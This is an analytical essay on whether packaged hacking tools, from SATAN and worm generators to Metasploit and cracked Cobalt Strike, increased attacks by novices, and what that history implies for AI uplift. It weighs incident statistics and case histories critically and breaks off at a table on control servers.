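# What exploit kits and other ready-made hacking tools suggest about AI and novice attackers

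## The question, the terms and how attacks are counted

Breaking into a computer usually takes a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit, which is code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits is expert work. But experts can package the results, and since the 1990s people without that expertise have been able to download, buy or rent these packages and run them. An older, dismissive name for these users is script kiddies. A more neutral word is novice, meaning an attacker who runs tools they couldn't write themselves.

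The packages raise an old worry that better tools reduce the skill an attack takes, so more people attack and more damage follows. AI has revived that worry. In July 2026 the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that computers have separated skill from ability and that AI is widening the gap fast. He recalls that in 1998 the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate it could take down the internet in 30 minutes, a claim that was partly bravado but rested on real skill. Script kiddies needed very little skill, and once their tools spread, "the number of potential attackers increased". Schneier expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond their makers' control, to spread from person to person in the same way.

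The word "potential" matters in that sentence because somebody who could attack may never try, and somebody who tries may fail. The argument depends on uplift, which is the increase in what a person can do, or the harm they can cause, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A novice without AI in 2026 still has about thirty years of ready-made hacking tools to choose from.

### The CERT chart

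The classic picture of the claim is a chart from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an incident-response team at Carnegie Mellon University. The US Defense Department's research agency founded the team after a worm spread across the Internet in 1988. The chart has two lines that cross. The "attack sophistication" line climbs from 1980 to the end of the 1990s, with labels running from password guessing to distributed attack tools, while the "intruder knowledge" line falls. CERT/CC's parent body, the Software Engineering Institute, printed the chart in a report on intrusion detection in January 2000. *Defending Yourself* (McHugh, Christie and Allen, 2000) reprinted it that autumn, and *Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks* (Lipson, 2002) used a version with newer attacks added.

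The idea predates CERT's drawing of it. GAO's *Information Security* (1996), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, contains a chart titled "Attackers Require Less Knowledge as Tool Sophistication Increases" and credits it to the Department of Defense. It is unclear whether CERT's staff redrew that chart or came up with the same picture independently.

The vertical axis of the CERT chart runs from "Low" to "High" without units, and the Software Engineering Institute cited no figures for either line. According to the accompanying text, intruders had gone from reaching tens or hundreds of systems by hand to reaching thousands with automated tools, and a footnote attributes this to "CERT/CC experience". The chart is probably based on the same experience, which deserves some weight because the team had by then responded to more than 20,000 incidents. But the chart is still a judgement,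 and CERT's files could hardly have supplied a measurement. In *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, Howard (1997) reviewed 4,299 of CERT's incident records and found specific information about the attacker in only 35 (0.8%). Eighteen of these mentioned particular individuals, mostly by place or nickname, and seventeen mentioned former employees. Toolkits appeared in 185 of the 4,299 records (4.3%).

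The claim also differs between sources. GAO wrote about the knowledge that an attack requires. The Software Engineering Institute wrote about the knowledge a novice needs to copy a known attack, and added that experienced intruders were getting smarter. By 2002, Lipson was saying that the average attacker's knowledge was declining because experts build toolkits that novices run with a mouse click. That average can fall simply because novices have joined, even if every expert is still active. Only Lipson's version is about who actually attacks, so only his requires a count of attackers, which nobody had.

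CERT did count reported incidents. The Software Engineering Institute put that count next to the chart, showing a rise of 75% from 1997 to 1998 and more than 120% the year after. But it also wrote that this growth reflected the growth of the Internet, and McHugh and colleagues described the two as roughly parallel. For the earlier years, Howard found that incidents fell relative to the size of the network, except for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. Break-ins that gave an intruder full control of a machine grew at a rate about 19% below that of connected machines. A typical machine was involved in an incident about once in 45 years. So the risk to any one machine seems to have gone down during the years when the Pentagon was charting the spread of easy tools.

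Much of the other evidence from the period concerned the supply of hacking information and skills. GAO's *Information Security* (1996), a statement for a Senate hearing two weeks after the report of the same name, concluded that anyone marginally computer-literate could quickly find the basics of hacking online. GAO's staff had searched the internet for "hacking" and got more than 20,000 results. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace* estimated that perhaps 20 million people had the means and skill to do some damage. Neither number measures how many people attacked anything.

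### The stages of an attack, and what a tool replaces

An attack for profit is a series of jobs, and a packaged tool does some of them.

| Stage | The work involved | Ready-made substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target | Search for machines with flawed software, or draw victims to a web page | Scanner, bought web traffic |
| Get in | Find a vulnerability and write an exploit that works | Published exploit code, attack framework, exploit kit |
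| Keep control and hide | Install software that takes remote orders, erase traces | Rootkit, the control software in an attack framework |
| Do the harm | Copy, lock or delete data, or flood the target | Ransomware builder, booter |
| Get paid | Extort the victim or sell the data, then move the money | Resale markets, money-laundering services |

An attack framework is a general-purpose set of exploits and control software, built for authorised security testing and also used by criminals. An exploit kit is a package, sold or rented, that automatically attacks the browsers of people who visit a web page. A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Cybercrime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of one stage of an attack to people who cannot perform it themselves.

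The hardest stage that a tool leaves undone matters most for a novice. Exploit kits cover many of the stages in the table. According to Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, they do everything from selecting vulnerable web traffic to delivering the malware, but the buyer must still turn infected machines into money. A booter's customer has almost nothing to do except name a target and pay, but gets much less in return, a website that is down for a while. CERT/CC's *Overview of Attack Trends* lists four phases in a typical automated attack, starting with the scan for victims, but scanners and exploits do none of the work of getting paid.

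A zero-day is a vulnerability that somebody attacks before the public knows of it or before a patch exists. Researchers who practise full disclosure publish a vulnerability at once, whether or not a patch exists. Those who practise coordinated disclosure tell the vendor first and publish once a patch is out or a deadline has passed. Most packaged tools exploit flaws that are already public, so publication can help novices and warn defenders on the same day. An AI agent is an AI model that runs commands and tools in a loop instead of only answering questions, so in principle it could do the work in any row of the table.

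### Four factors

The chain from better tools to more damage hides a multiplication:

expected harm = active attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × average loss per success

This is true by definition, as long as each average covers all the attackers. It is useful because anyone who makes a claim about "more attackers" must also say what happens to the other three terms. In an invented example, 100 skilled attackers are at work when a new tool appears, and 900 novices join them.

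| | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Loss per success | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 100 | 50 | 4% | $10,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Novices | 900 | 10 | 1% | $1,000 | $90,000 |
| Together | 1,000 | 14 | 2.1% | $7,207 | $2,090,000 |

The number of attackers has risen tenfold, while total harm has risen by 4.5%. The newcomers try less often, fail more often and pick smaller victims, so they lower the average number of attempts per attacker, the average success rate and the average size of victim.

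Under other assumptions, the same calculation gives a large increase in harm. If the tool made the novices as skilled and as active as the experts, harm would rise tenfold, to $20 million. If no novices joined but the experts used the tool to make twice as many attempts, harm would double, so a tool usually discussed as an aid to novices may do its damage through experts.

Now suppose one novice success in a thousand is a disaster costing $50 million, because the victim is a hospital network or the program spreads further than its user intended. The average loss per novice success is then about $51,000, and the expected harm from the novices' 90 successes is about $4.6 million, more than twice that from the experts. Yet about nine years out of ten would pass without such a disaster, and loss counts from those years would greatly understate the harm to expect from novices.

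The factors also affect one another. Lipson describes a cycle in the life of a vulnerability: a few skilled intruders use it first, novices follow with crude tools, incidents peak once automated tools are widespread, and then advisories and patches bring the number down. The spread of a tool thus helps to lower its success rate, though slowly, because many users never patch. Novices with the same tool also tend to succeed or fail together because, as an anonymous reader commented under Schneier's essay, the same defences stop them all and the same hole admits them all. Additional novices with that tool therefore add very little risk for a well-patched organisation.

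### How each factor is measured

The number of active attackers is the hardest to get. Court records give ages, motives and sometimes a fair picture of skill, but only for people the police caught, and careless beginners are presumably easier to catch than professionals. In the 1994 break-in at the US Air Force's Rome Laboratory, one of GAO's main cases, investigators caught only one of the two intruders. Customer databases leaked from criminal services come closer to a full count, because they list accounts and payments, and often the attacks each account ordered. But one person can hold several accounts, many accounts are never used to launch an attack, and each leak covers only one service, which was run badly enough to lose its records.

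Researchers count attempted attacks using honeypots (decoy computers set up to record attacks) and the detections that security companies collect from customers' machines. Honeypots record attacks that sweep the whole Internet but miss attackers who target a single company. They also count connections rather than attackers, and one person with one script can make millions of connections.

Detections also tend to overstate the share of attacks that come from packaged tools. Many products rely on signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, and packaged tools are the kind of attack signatures describe. McHugh and colleagues point out that such products cannot detect a truly novel attack. Using data from the security company Symantec, Allodi reports that the top 10% of vulnerabilities account for 90% of attacks across a million Internet users, and suggests that many buyers sharing the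 same few tools could explain the concentration. That is plausible, though the detection bias may produce some of it. Allodi argues that an exploit missing from the data may well exist, but that one behind hundreds of thousands of attacks would be unlikely to go unnoticed. The data are therefore decent for mass attacks but poor for targeted ones. Signatures also can't distinguish one buyer of a tool from another.

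Companies often publish detections as market shares, and a kit's share can rise even as the number of attacks detected from it falls. If its share of all detected attacks doubles from 30% to 60% while the total drops from a million to 400,000, the kit has gone from 300,000 attacks to 240,000.

The number of attacks depends on what is counted as one. *Attack Trends* (Schneier, 2005) reports that one monitoring firm logged 523 billion network events in 2004 and investigated 648,000 tickets. CERT's yearly total of reported incidents rose from 6 in 1988 to 2,412 in 1995 and 137,529 in 2003, but an incident could involve one site or thousands. When the total more than doubled in 2001, a CERT analyst quoted in Datamation's *Steep Rise in Net Viruses, Software Security Flaws* said this was basically due to greater awareness of what counts as an incident. CERT/CC (2004) later stopped publishing the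 total because, it said, automated tools had made attacks so common that the count indicated little about their scope or impact.

Calculating a success rate requires counting failed attacks as well as successful ones, and victims seldom notice either. The best early figures come from the Pentagon's tests of its own systems. Its testers launched 38,000 attacks from 1992 on, and GAO reports that 65% got in. The targets detected 988 of the successful attacks, about 4%, and reported 267 of those. The testers were professionals, so the 65% doesn't show how often novices would succeed, but the 4% shows that statistics based on what victims noticed can miss most successful attacks. Severe incidents are reported more often. Howard estimated that at most 4% of them never reached CERT, while incidents merely above average in length and number of sites had about a 1 in 2.6 chance of being reported.

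Most loss figures are victims' own estimates, which depend on what each victim includes. The Air Force put the cost of the Rome Laboratory break-in at over $500,000. According to GAO, that figure included investigation, repairs and lost staff time, but not the value of the copied research or the damage at other sites the intruders reached from the laboratory.

Surveys add up these estimates and magnify their errors. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained why in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). Most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal, so even a representative sample of the population can give a misleading picture of losses, and nobody checks the answers. When a survey of 1,000 people is scaled up to 200 million adults, each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate.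 If that claim is false, no opposite error can cancel it, because nobody reports a negative loss.

The Software Engineering Institute relied on such a survey in the pages around its chart, citing an average loss of $256,044 across 91 respondents, or about $23.3 million in total. If one respondent had reported $20 million of that, the other 90 would have averaged under $37,000.

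## Scanners, worm generators and teenage attackers, 1995 to 2004

### SATAN

In April 1995 two security researchers, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, released a free scanner called SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. According to an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, it examined the network services that a machine offered and reported what it found. It could point out weaknesses but could not break in, so users had to carry out every later stage of an attack themselves.

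Newspapers expected a disaster. *Quotes about SATAN*, a page on Farmer's website, shows that the Oakland Tribune compared releasing the program to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses, and the San Jose Mercury compared it to giving away rocket launchers in libraries and schools. In Britain, The Independent said on release day that the program would put "enormous power into the hands of malicious hackers".

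Two days later, in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, Christopher Klaus (1995) congratulated the readers of two security mailing lists on surviving SATAN. He doubted that many hackers would use it. It needed a web browser, the programming language Perl and 32 megabytes of memory, which was a lot at the time, and Klaus thought most hackers couldn't run anything harder than a "no brainer script". He had written a rival scanner, the Internet Security Scanner (ISS), so he was not neutral. But he also suggested checking with CERT whether break-ins had jumped.

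CERT published three summaries of current attacks during the rest of 1995, and none mentions SATAN. In July, the CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:01* (1995) listed forged network addresses, programs that steal passwords from network traffic, and attacks on NFS, a system for sharing files. In September, *CERT Summary CS-95:02* (1995) reported scans with ISS, and CERT knew of many systems where intruders had used the results to take full control. CERT was still receiving several reports of ISS scans each week in November, according to *CERT Summary CS-95:03* (1995).

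So the newspapers were right that scanners help intruders, but they focused on the wrong scanner. ISS had been in circulation since at least 1993, and any effect SATAN added was too small for CERT to single out. But SATAN also examined NFS, and the July summary noted a large increase in attacks and probes against NFS, so some of those probes may have come from SATAN.

Yearly incident totals are only a rough guide to novice attacks. Incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center rose by 75% in 1994, to 2,341, but by only 3% in 1995, the year SATAN was released. CERT attributed the slower growth to other response teams taking some of the reports, sites handling repeat incidents themselves, and its own staff getting better at recognising when several reports described one incident. The 3% rise makes a large wave of novice break-ins unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Richard Pethia,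 CERT's manager, told a Senate subcommittee in 1996 that even "technically naive" people could now scan the Internet for vulnerable machines, but he did not estimate how many did.

### Mafiaboy

Over about a week in February 2000, a 15-year-old from Montreal who called himself Mafiaboy intermittently knocked out the websites of Yahoo, Amazon, eBay, CNN and Dell. He used distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic from many hijacked machines at once. Ready-made programs for coordinating such attacks, including Trinoo and Tribe Flood Network, had been circulating since 1999. It is unclear which program he used, but IT World Canada treated his arrest as confirmation that script kiddies were to blame.

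The program generated the flood of traffic, but Mafiaboy had to gather the computers that sent it. According to the National Infrastructure Protection Center (2001), an American body that worked with the FBI, he pleaded guilty to 56 counts, some of them for unauthorised access to other sites, including US universities. He presumably launched his attacks from computers at those sites. Gathering them took persistence and perhaps a little skill, and customers of the later booters didn't have to do it.

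The attack on CNN disrupted its site, and more than 1,200 others it hosted, for over four hours. The Yankee Group, a market research firm, put the cost of the whole series of attacks at $1.2 billion. That figure is hard to reach from lost sales. Middleton's *Mafiaboy* reports an estimate that Amazon lost $200,000 to $300,000 an hour, and IT World Canada counted eleven affected sites. If all eleven had been down for four hours and lost $300,000 an hour, the total would be $13.2 million. The trial prosecutor reportedly estimated about $7.5 million, which is the same order of magnitude as that total.

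Mafiaboy's guilty plea established much less. It covered mischief to property "in excess of $5000", a legal threshold rather than a measurement of the damage. Genosko's *The Case of 'Mafiaboy' and the Rhetorical Limits of Hacktivism* records that the court sentenced him in September 2001 to eight months' detention and a year's probation. His lawyer had argued that he was testing the sites' security.

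### The Kournikova worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. On 12 February 2001, Jan de Wit released one that arrived as an e-mail attachment disguised as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. Opening the attachment sent the worm to everyone in the recipient's address book.

De Wit was 20 and worked in a computer shop in the Dutch town of Sneek. He admitted making the worm with a virus creation toolkit and said he had posted it to a newsgroup "without thinking", according to Pinsent Masons' *Kournikova worm creator loses appeal* (2002). The toolkit supplied the code, but De Wit still had to supply the bait, because the worm spread only if people clicked on it. He was still an enthusiast; InfoSec News' *Kournikova virus kiddie gets 150 hours community service* reports that he owned a collection of about 7,200 viruses. The mayor of Sneek was impressed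 enough by his programming to make him a tentative job offer, according to Tech Monitor's *Everything you need to know about the Anna Kournikova worm*.

Estimates of the Kournikova worm's spread differ roughly tenfold. Lambers (2001), in a legal note on the verdict, put the number of infected computers in the hundreds of thousands, while Pinsent Masons' *Kournikova virus author gets community service* put it in the millions. The worm clogged mail systems but altered no files. The FBI sent the Dutch court a damage figure of $166,000, based on reports from 55 firms, or about $3,000 per firm. The Register reported that the court set this figure aside for lack of detail. The court sentenced de Wit to 150 hours of community service, when the maximum was four years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

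Relying on a generator also made the worm easier to stop. Phil Wood of the antivirus company Sophos told the journalist Macalister Hall, in *Don't catch me if you can*, that viruses built with kits are almost all the same, so an analyst could produce a fix for this one in about 20 minutes. He said it caused "very little problem" after a brief period of very fast spread. His argument is plausible, though his company sold such fixes, so he had some interest in making them sound quick.

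### Blaster and its variant

Microsoft announced a serious flaw in Windows on 16 July 2003 and released a patch. Ten days later a working exploit was public, and the Blaster worm followed on 11 August. Unlike the Kournikova worm, it broke into unpatched machines over the network without anyone having to click. Its author, whom the police never caught, had copied the exploit. The security researcher Marc Maiffret traced the code to a Chinese group named Xfocus, according to eWeek's *Computer Infection Snarls Global Networks*. The author also made a mistake in generating the random numbers that the worm used to choose its victims. So even the original worm was partly assembled from other people's code, by somebody who could build a worm but perhaps not an exploit.

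Jeffrey Parson, a teenager from Minnesota, took the finished worm and changed it.

| | Original Blaster | Parson's variant |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 11 August 2003 | 12 August 2003 |
| Taken from others | The exploit | The entire worm |
| Added by the author | Code to spread and to flood Microsoft's update site | Remote access to some infected machines, and about 50 hijacked machines to start from |
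| Machines infected | 8 to 16 million | More than 48,000 |
| Damage claimed | $25 billion | $1.2 million |

The infection counts come from different methods. HITB's *MSBlast epidemic far larger than believed* (2004) reports that about 8 million computers had used Microsoft's removal tool and that Microsoft had offered it to 16 million, though the second figure probably includes some computers more than once. Microsoft's tally may also include variants. The only figures for Parson's worm come from the prosecution. They rose from at least 7,000 in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Minneapolis, Minnesota 18 year old Arrested for Developing and Releasing B Variant* (2003) to over 48,000 in *Minnesota Man Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison* (2005).

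By these figures, the variant infected about 0.6% as many machines as the original, or 0.3% if the higher Microsoft count is right. The gap would be much smaller using Symantec's early count of 125,000 Blaster infections, but that count came from probes in the first days, whereas Microsoft counted machines that removed the worm. The 48,000 figure probably overstates what Parson added, because his worm used the same flaw as the original, so the original could have infected many of those machines anyway.

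Wood recalled seeing the $25 billion figure for Blaster, and told Macalister Hall that "it just can't be". A rough calculation supports him. Datamation's *Blaster-B Worm Author Gets 18 Months in Jail* reports that the prosecution put the cost of the variant at $1.2 million, which comes to $25 per infected machine. At that rate, the original worm would have cost $200 million to $400 million. The rate may be too low for large organisations, since a survey of 19 research universities found that they spent an average of about $300,000 each recovering from Blaster and its variants. But a total of $25 billion would require an average cost of over $3,000 for each of 8 million machines.

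Parson got 18 months in prison. He also owed Microsoft $500,000, but the company agreed to accept 225 hours of community service instead, according to the Associated Press article *Teen hacker behind 'Blaster' worm won't have to pay $500,000 penalty* (2005).

### Sasser

The Sasser worm superficially resembles these cases. Sven Jaschan, a student at a German vocational college, released it from his bedroom around his 18th birthday, at the end of April 2004. It broke into unpatched Windows machines and made them restart repeatedly. Australian trains stopped, Delta cancelled flights, and a Finnish bank closed all its branches for several hours.

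But Jaschan could program. He had already written the e-mail worm Netsky, in 29 versions by his own count, and he developed Sasser from it. DW's *Police Call 'Sasser' Programmer a Bottom-Feeding Hacker* (2004) reports that investigators called him a "scriptkiddy" because he had relied on existing code. The code they pointed to was Netsky's, which he had confessed to writing. The Vindicator's *Police find Sasser worm's source on computer* quotes Microsoft's chief counsel describing him as "experienced with computer code".

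The police were partly right. Macalister Hall reports that they alleged Jaschan began with basic virus code from a hackers' website. Somebody else had published an exploit for the Windows flaw on 29 April, just before Sasser appeared, and Jaschan probably borrowed it, much as Blaster's author had borrowed one. One of his teachers thought him good but not exceptional. That puts him well below the people who find vulnerabilities and well above de Wit, who was two years older and needed a worm generator. The label "teenage hacker" covers both Jaschan and Parson, so it doesn't show which of them could have written the worm he released.

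The difference in skill seems to have mattered. In the first half of 2004, Jaschan's worms were six of the ten most reported viruses on Sophos's list and made up about 70% of the reports in it. Someone who understands the code can keep changing it after antivirus companies catch up, as Jaschan did for months.

Sasser's reach and cost are as uncertain as Blaster's. An early estimate in Network Computing's *Fast-Spreading Worm Has Infected As Many As 1 Million PCs* (2004) started at 500,000 machines, while DW's *Sasser Worm Maker Gets Light Sentence* (2005) gives up to 18 million. Prosecutors could document about €130,000 in damage, from 143 claimants according to DW's *Sasser Creator Charged with Computer Sabotage* (2004). That is less than the $250,000 reward Microsoft paid the informants who turned Jaschan in. The true damage was surely higher, as the prosecutors believed, because companies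 did not want to admit that a worm had got in, and one of the largest suspected victims refused to help the investigation. Jaschan, who by then had a job at a security company, received a suspended sentence of 21 months.

### Disruption without profit

The usual lesson from these years is that novices could cause wide, short disruption but rarely made money. The claim about disruption holds up fairly well. De Wit and Parson each reached tens of thousands of machines or more with a single release, because the worms copied themselves. Blaster was not short-lived, however, and was still scanning for victims a year later. The actual losses also leave out failed attacks. Middleton reports that Mafiaboy also attacked nine of the 13 root name servers, the computers at the top of the system that translates Internet names into addresses. Had those attacks worked, the harm could have gone far beyond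 eleven websites.

None of these young men seems to have earned anything from the attacks themselves, but there is little sign that any of them tried to, so we can't tell from their cases whether novices were unable to profit or simply weren't interested. De Wit said he wanted to test whether e-mail users had learned anything from an earlier worm, according to Pinsent Masons' *Kournikova virus author on trial*. The prosecutor in Jaschan's case thought he wanted to be famous among other virus writers. Parson had given himself remote access to other people's computers, which a criminal with a buyer could have sold, but he was charged with damage, not theft or extortion.

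These are also the cases that came to court. Mafiaboy allegedly bragged, de Wit gave himself up, and a fellow student informed on Jaschan. A novice who quietly stole card numbers would have had less reason to boast and would have been more likely to go unrecorded.

Some worm writers already cared about money. One version of Bagle, a worm that competed with Netsky for the same machines, contained a hidden message cursing Netsky's author and telling him not to ruin "our bussiness". By 2008, some reports put cybercrime on a par with the illegal drug trade, according to *Remember Mafiaboy?* by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

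## Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

### What Metasploit put in one place

Blaster's author copied a published exploit but still had to build the rest of the worm around it. A few months later, in late 2003, the security researcher HD Moore released Metasploit, a free attack framework that includes ready-made versions of many of the parts around an exploit.

Metasploit divides an attack into interchangeable parts. An exploit module gets into a machine through one flaw. A payload is the code that runs there afterwards, for example to give the user remote control. Other parts disguise the payload or pad it so that it runs reliably. Somebody who writes a new exploit can therefore use an existing payload, and somebody who runs the exploit can pick a module, a payload and a target without writing any code.

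Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their networks and report how they did it, need exploits that work and that they can trust. Before Metasploit, they could buy a commercial framework such as Core Impact or Canvas, or search online for exploit code of doubtful quality. *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks in 4 Years* (Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, 2007) quotes a survey of security tools that describes the commercial products as having served "wealthy users on all sides of the ethical spectrum", and Metasploit as bringing the same capability to the masses. Metasploit ranked fifth in that survey and was the only newcomer in the top 15.

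Linux Magazine's 2008 column *Metasploit* describes how the framework changed a capable user's habits. Years earlier, the columnist would have tried to write an exploit for a new flaw, or traded a favour with someone who knew someone who had one. By 2008 it was easier to wait a few days or weeks for a Metasploit module. The framework saved the columnist some work, but it offered more to novices, who couldn't write the exploit themselves and had few favours to trade for one.

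The novice still had to find vulnerable machines and, if the aim was money, a way to get paid. The graphical interface was also badly suited to large numbers of targets, so launching one exploit at thousands of machines meant automating the attack from the command line.

### The 2007 honeypot study

If Metasploit had led many novices to start attacking computers, honeypots might have recorded their attacks. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, who worked at the Eurecom Institute in France, looked for such attacks in honeypot data. Attack traffic doesn't show whether the attacker is a novice, so they searched for traces of Metasploit, assuming it was the tool a person without expertise would most likely use.

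Their data came from the Leurré.com project, which ran about 50 honeypot platforms in 30 countries. Each platform imitated three machines, and the records covered nearly four years. The project sorts its records into clusters of source addresses that behaved in nearly the same way towards a platform, which suggests that they were running the same tool. The database held about 150,000 clusters.

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier attacked one of their own platforms in a laboratory to learn how Metasploit attacks appear in honeypot data. They ran every exploit in release 2.7 with every available payload, producing about 4,000 recordings. They turned each recording into a signature listing the network ports the attack contacted, the number of machines it hit and the number of packets each machine received. About 19,000 clusters in the database matched at least one signature.

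That was far too many. One exploit alone matched 3,287 clusters, presumably because many unrelated programs contact the same port in much the same way. The researchers therefore used the dates on which Metasploit's modules and versions came out to pick the clusters most likely to be genuine. They did this in three passes:

| Rule for keeping a cluster | Clusters kept | What the rule guarantees |
|---|---|---|
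| Busiest day within five days of the module's original release | 700 | A peak near the release |
| Busiest day within five days of a later Metasploit release | About 1,300 | A peak near a release |
| First appearance within two days of any release | 80 | Some activity within two days of a release |

For the first two rules, a cluster that already existed also had to have a day near the release when its activity was more than two standard deviations above its average for the surrounding two months.

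Attacks in the 700 clusters peaked one day after a module's release, and nearly all of the burst came between the day before the release and two days after it. The sources were in 72 countries, with 21% in the United States. The volume was small, with fewer than 500 attacking addresses on the busiest day even when the clusters from all three passes and every release are combined.

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier had expected attacks to build to a peak as a few novices noticed a new module and told others, and then to tail off over days or weeks. They found a spike instead, and inferred that the users were organised people who watched for new releases and probably had hijacked machines ready to try them on a large scale.

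The spike is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main rule excluded every cluster whose busiest day was more than five days from the release. If novices had discovered a module three weeks late and used it heavily, the rule would have excluded their attacks. The rule based on first appearances has a similar problem. Each of its 80 clusters must include at least one address that attacked within two days of a release, so the rule guarantees a burst of at least 80 addresses.

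The filter can't explain everything, though. If the busiest days of the 19,000 clusters had fallen at random over about 1,400 days, an 11-day window around one release date would have caught about 150 clusters. The researchers found 700, so most of these probably have some connection with the release. The clusters tied to later releases are more doubtful, because as many as seven further windows could have caught about 1,000 by chance, and the researchers found 1,300. Both estimates are rough, since one outbreak can create many clusters at once. A connection with the release also doesn't prove that the attackers used Metasploit. Modules often appear while a flaw is in the news and other programs are attacking it too, which could explain some of the attacks that came before the release.

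The quick fade is better evidence than the early peak. A cluster that peaked on the second day and then declined over a month could have passed the main rule, so a gradual decline in use by novices had some chance of appearing in the results, but it didn't. Low, steady use over many months would probably have failed the rule, though.

The honeypots could also record only a small share of attacks. The project watched about 150 addresses out of some 4 billion, so a novice who attacked 1,000 random addresses had about a 1 in 27,000 chance of touching one of them. Someone who used the graphical interface on a few chosen targets, as one would expect a beginner to do at first, had almost no chance of being recorded. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier acknowledged that they were seeing only very broad scans. They also had to leave out exploits that wait for a victim to connect, because these produced no traffic.

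The number of addresses also doesn't show how many people were involved. In one burst, almost 230 addresses, mostly in Germany and Spain, attacked the same two platforms in one day with what looked like the same exploit. That could easily be one person with a set of hijacked machines, and it's probably not 230 novices who all chose the same targets. So it's reasonable to infer that some users were organised, and the study is decent evidence against large waves of novices scanning the whole Internet after each release. But it doesn't show how many novices used Metasploit on a smaller scale.

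### Which came first, the module or the attack

Garrity (2024), in *Weaponized Vulnerabilities Deserve a Seat at The Prioritization Table*, checked how many Metasploit modules target vulnerabilities that the security company VulnCheck lists as having evidence of real attacks. Overall, 26% did, but the share was 56% for vulnerabilities from 2020 to 2024 and only 19% for older ones. Garrity suspects that much of this gap comes from record-keeping, since evidence of older attacks is harder to find. Even for recent years, nearly half of the modules have no known attack associated with them, so a ready-made exploit doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, or at least that its use will be detected.

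Of the 665 modules that did match, 443 (about two thirds) were available on or before the date of the evidence. The first attack may have come much earlier than the evidence, so this doesn't show that attackers usually waited for Metasploit. If a 2008 flaw joined the list because of a report from 2021, its module would seem to have come first by more than a decade. The other 222 modules came out after the evidence, so in at least that many cases attackers were exploiting the flaw before Metasploit had a module for it.

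A match also doesn't show that the attackers used the module. Many attackers evidently work without public code, since Recorded Future's *H1 2025 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2025) found public exploits for only 42% of the 161 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first half of 2025.

### Who used Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012, is a commercial framework for use after a break-in. The operator uses a small program called Beacon, running on the victim's machine, to explore the system, move to other machines and bring in more software, such as ransomware. Someone still has to get Beacon onto the first machine, typically with a deceptive email.

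Fortra, the company that owns Cobalt Strike, vets its customers. When Microsoft's investigators tried to buy a copy to study, Fortra turned them down, according to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* (2023). Criminals got the program anyway by stealing older versions and altering them to run without a licence. Microsoft and Fortra analysed about 50,000 different cracked copies.

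Most known users of cracked Cobalt Strike were organised groups. Jason Lyons, a ransomware investigator at Microsoft, kept finding that it was "the tool in the middle" of ransomware attacks. In 2021, intruders used it to attack Ireland's public health service. They got in with a phishing email and a malicious spreadsheet, then spent weeks moving from hospital to hospital, and controlled more than 80% of the IT system by the time they demanded a ransom. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware deployed through cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Microsoft also saw groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies.

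Britain's National Crime Agency puts more emphasis on beginners. Its director of threat leadership, Paul Foster, said that illegal versions of Cobalt Strike let criminals launch damaging attacks "with little or no technical expertise". The agency says the legal product comes with free training guides and videos, which criminals can also use. These could plausibly reduce the skill an attacker needs. But the agency doesn't say how many beginners use the illegal versions, and the investigations it names (Ryuk, Trickbot and Conti) concern established criminal operations.

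Microsoft's evidence has the opposite bias, because its investigators started from ransomware cases and an association of healthcare organisations joined the resulting lawsuit. The suit named 16 groups, including ransomware developers, extortionists and sellers of cracked copies. A beginner who broke into a small firm's network and didn't know what to do next would probably not have been named, and Microsoft admitted that it didn't know exactly who the criminals were. The evidence does show that organised groups caused the best-known damage. Cracked copies may also have helped moderately skilled people join those groups, since a gang that already has ransomware and a way of collecting payment can use somebody who can follow a manual.

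### The action against cracked copies

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and the healthcare association to disrupt the servers that controlled cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. They relied partly on copyright law. Fortra could identify many of the illegal copies because every copy it sells carries a unique licence number, and it supplied more than 200 illegitimate numbers that led to 3,500 servers.

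The early results were moderate. By July 2023, Microsoft reported that the number of servers running cracked copies of Cobalt Strike that it detected per day, nearly 1,000 at the start, had fallen by 25% worldwide and by 50% in the United States. Some operators were moving their servers to China and Russia. In June 2024, police forces led by the National Crime Agency reported 690 further instances to hosting companies in 27 countries, and within a week 593 of them were offline.

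In March 2025, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported the best-known figure, an 80% drop over two years in the number of unauthorised copies observed in the wild. Fortra has an interest in reporting a large drop, and it didn't explain how it counted the copies. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* repeated the figure with comments from Fortra and Microsoft but no separate count.

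Spamhaus, which tracks servers used to control infected machines, provides a partial check. Its *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2026) shows that Cobalt Strike was still the most common program on such servers throughout 2025. The big fall appears only in *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026. The table gives the number of control servers Spamhaus found for Cobalt Strike and two free frameworks, Sliver and Havoc.

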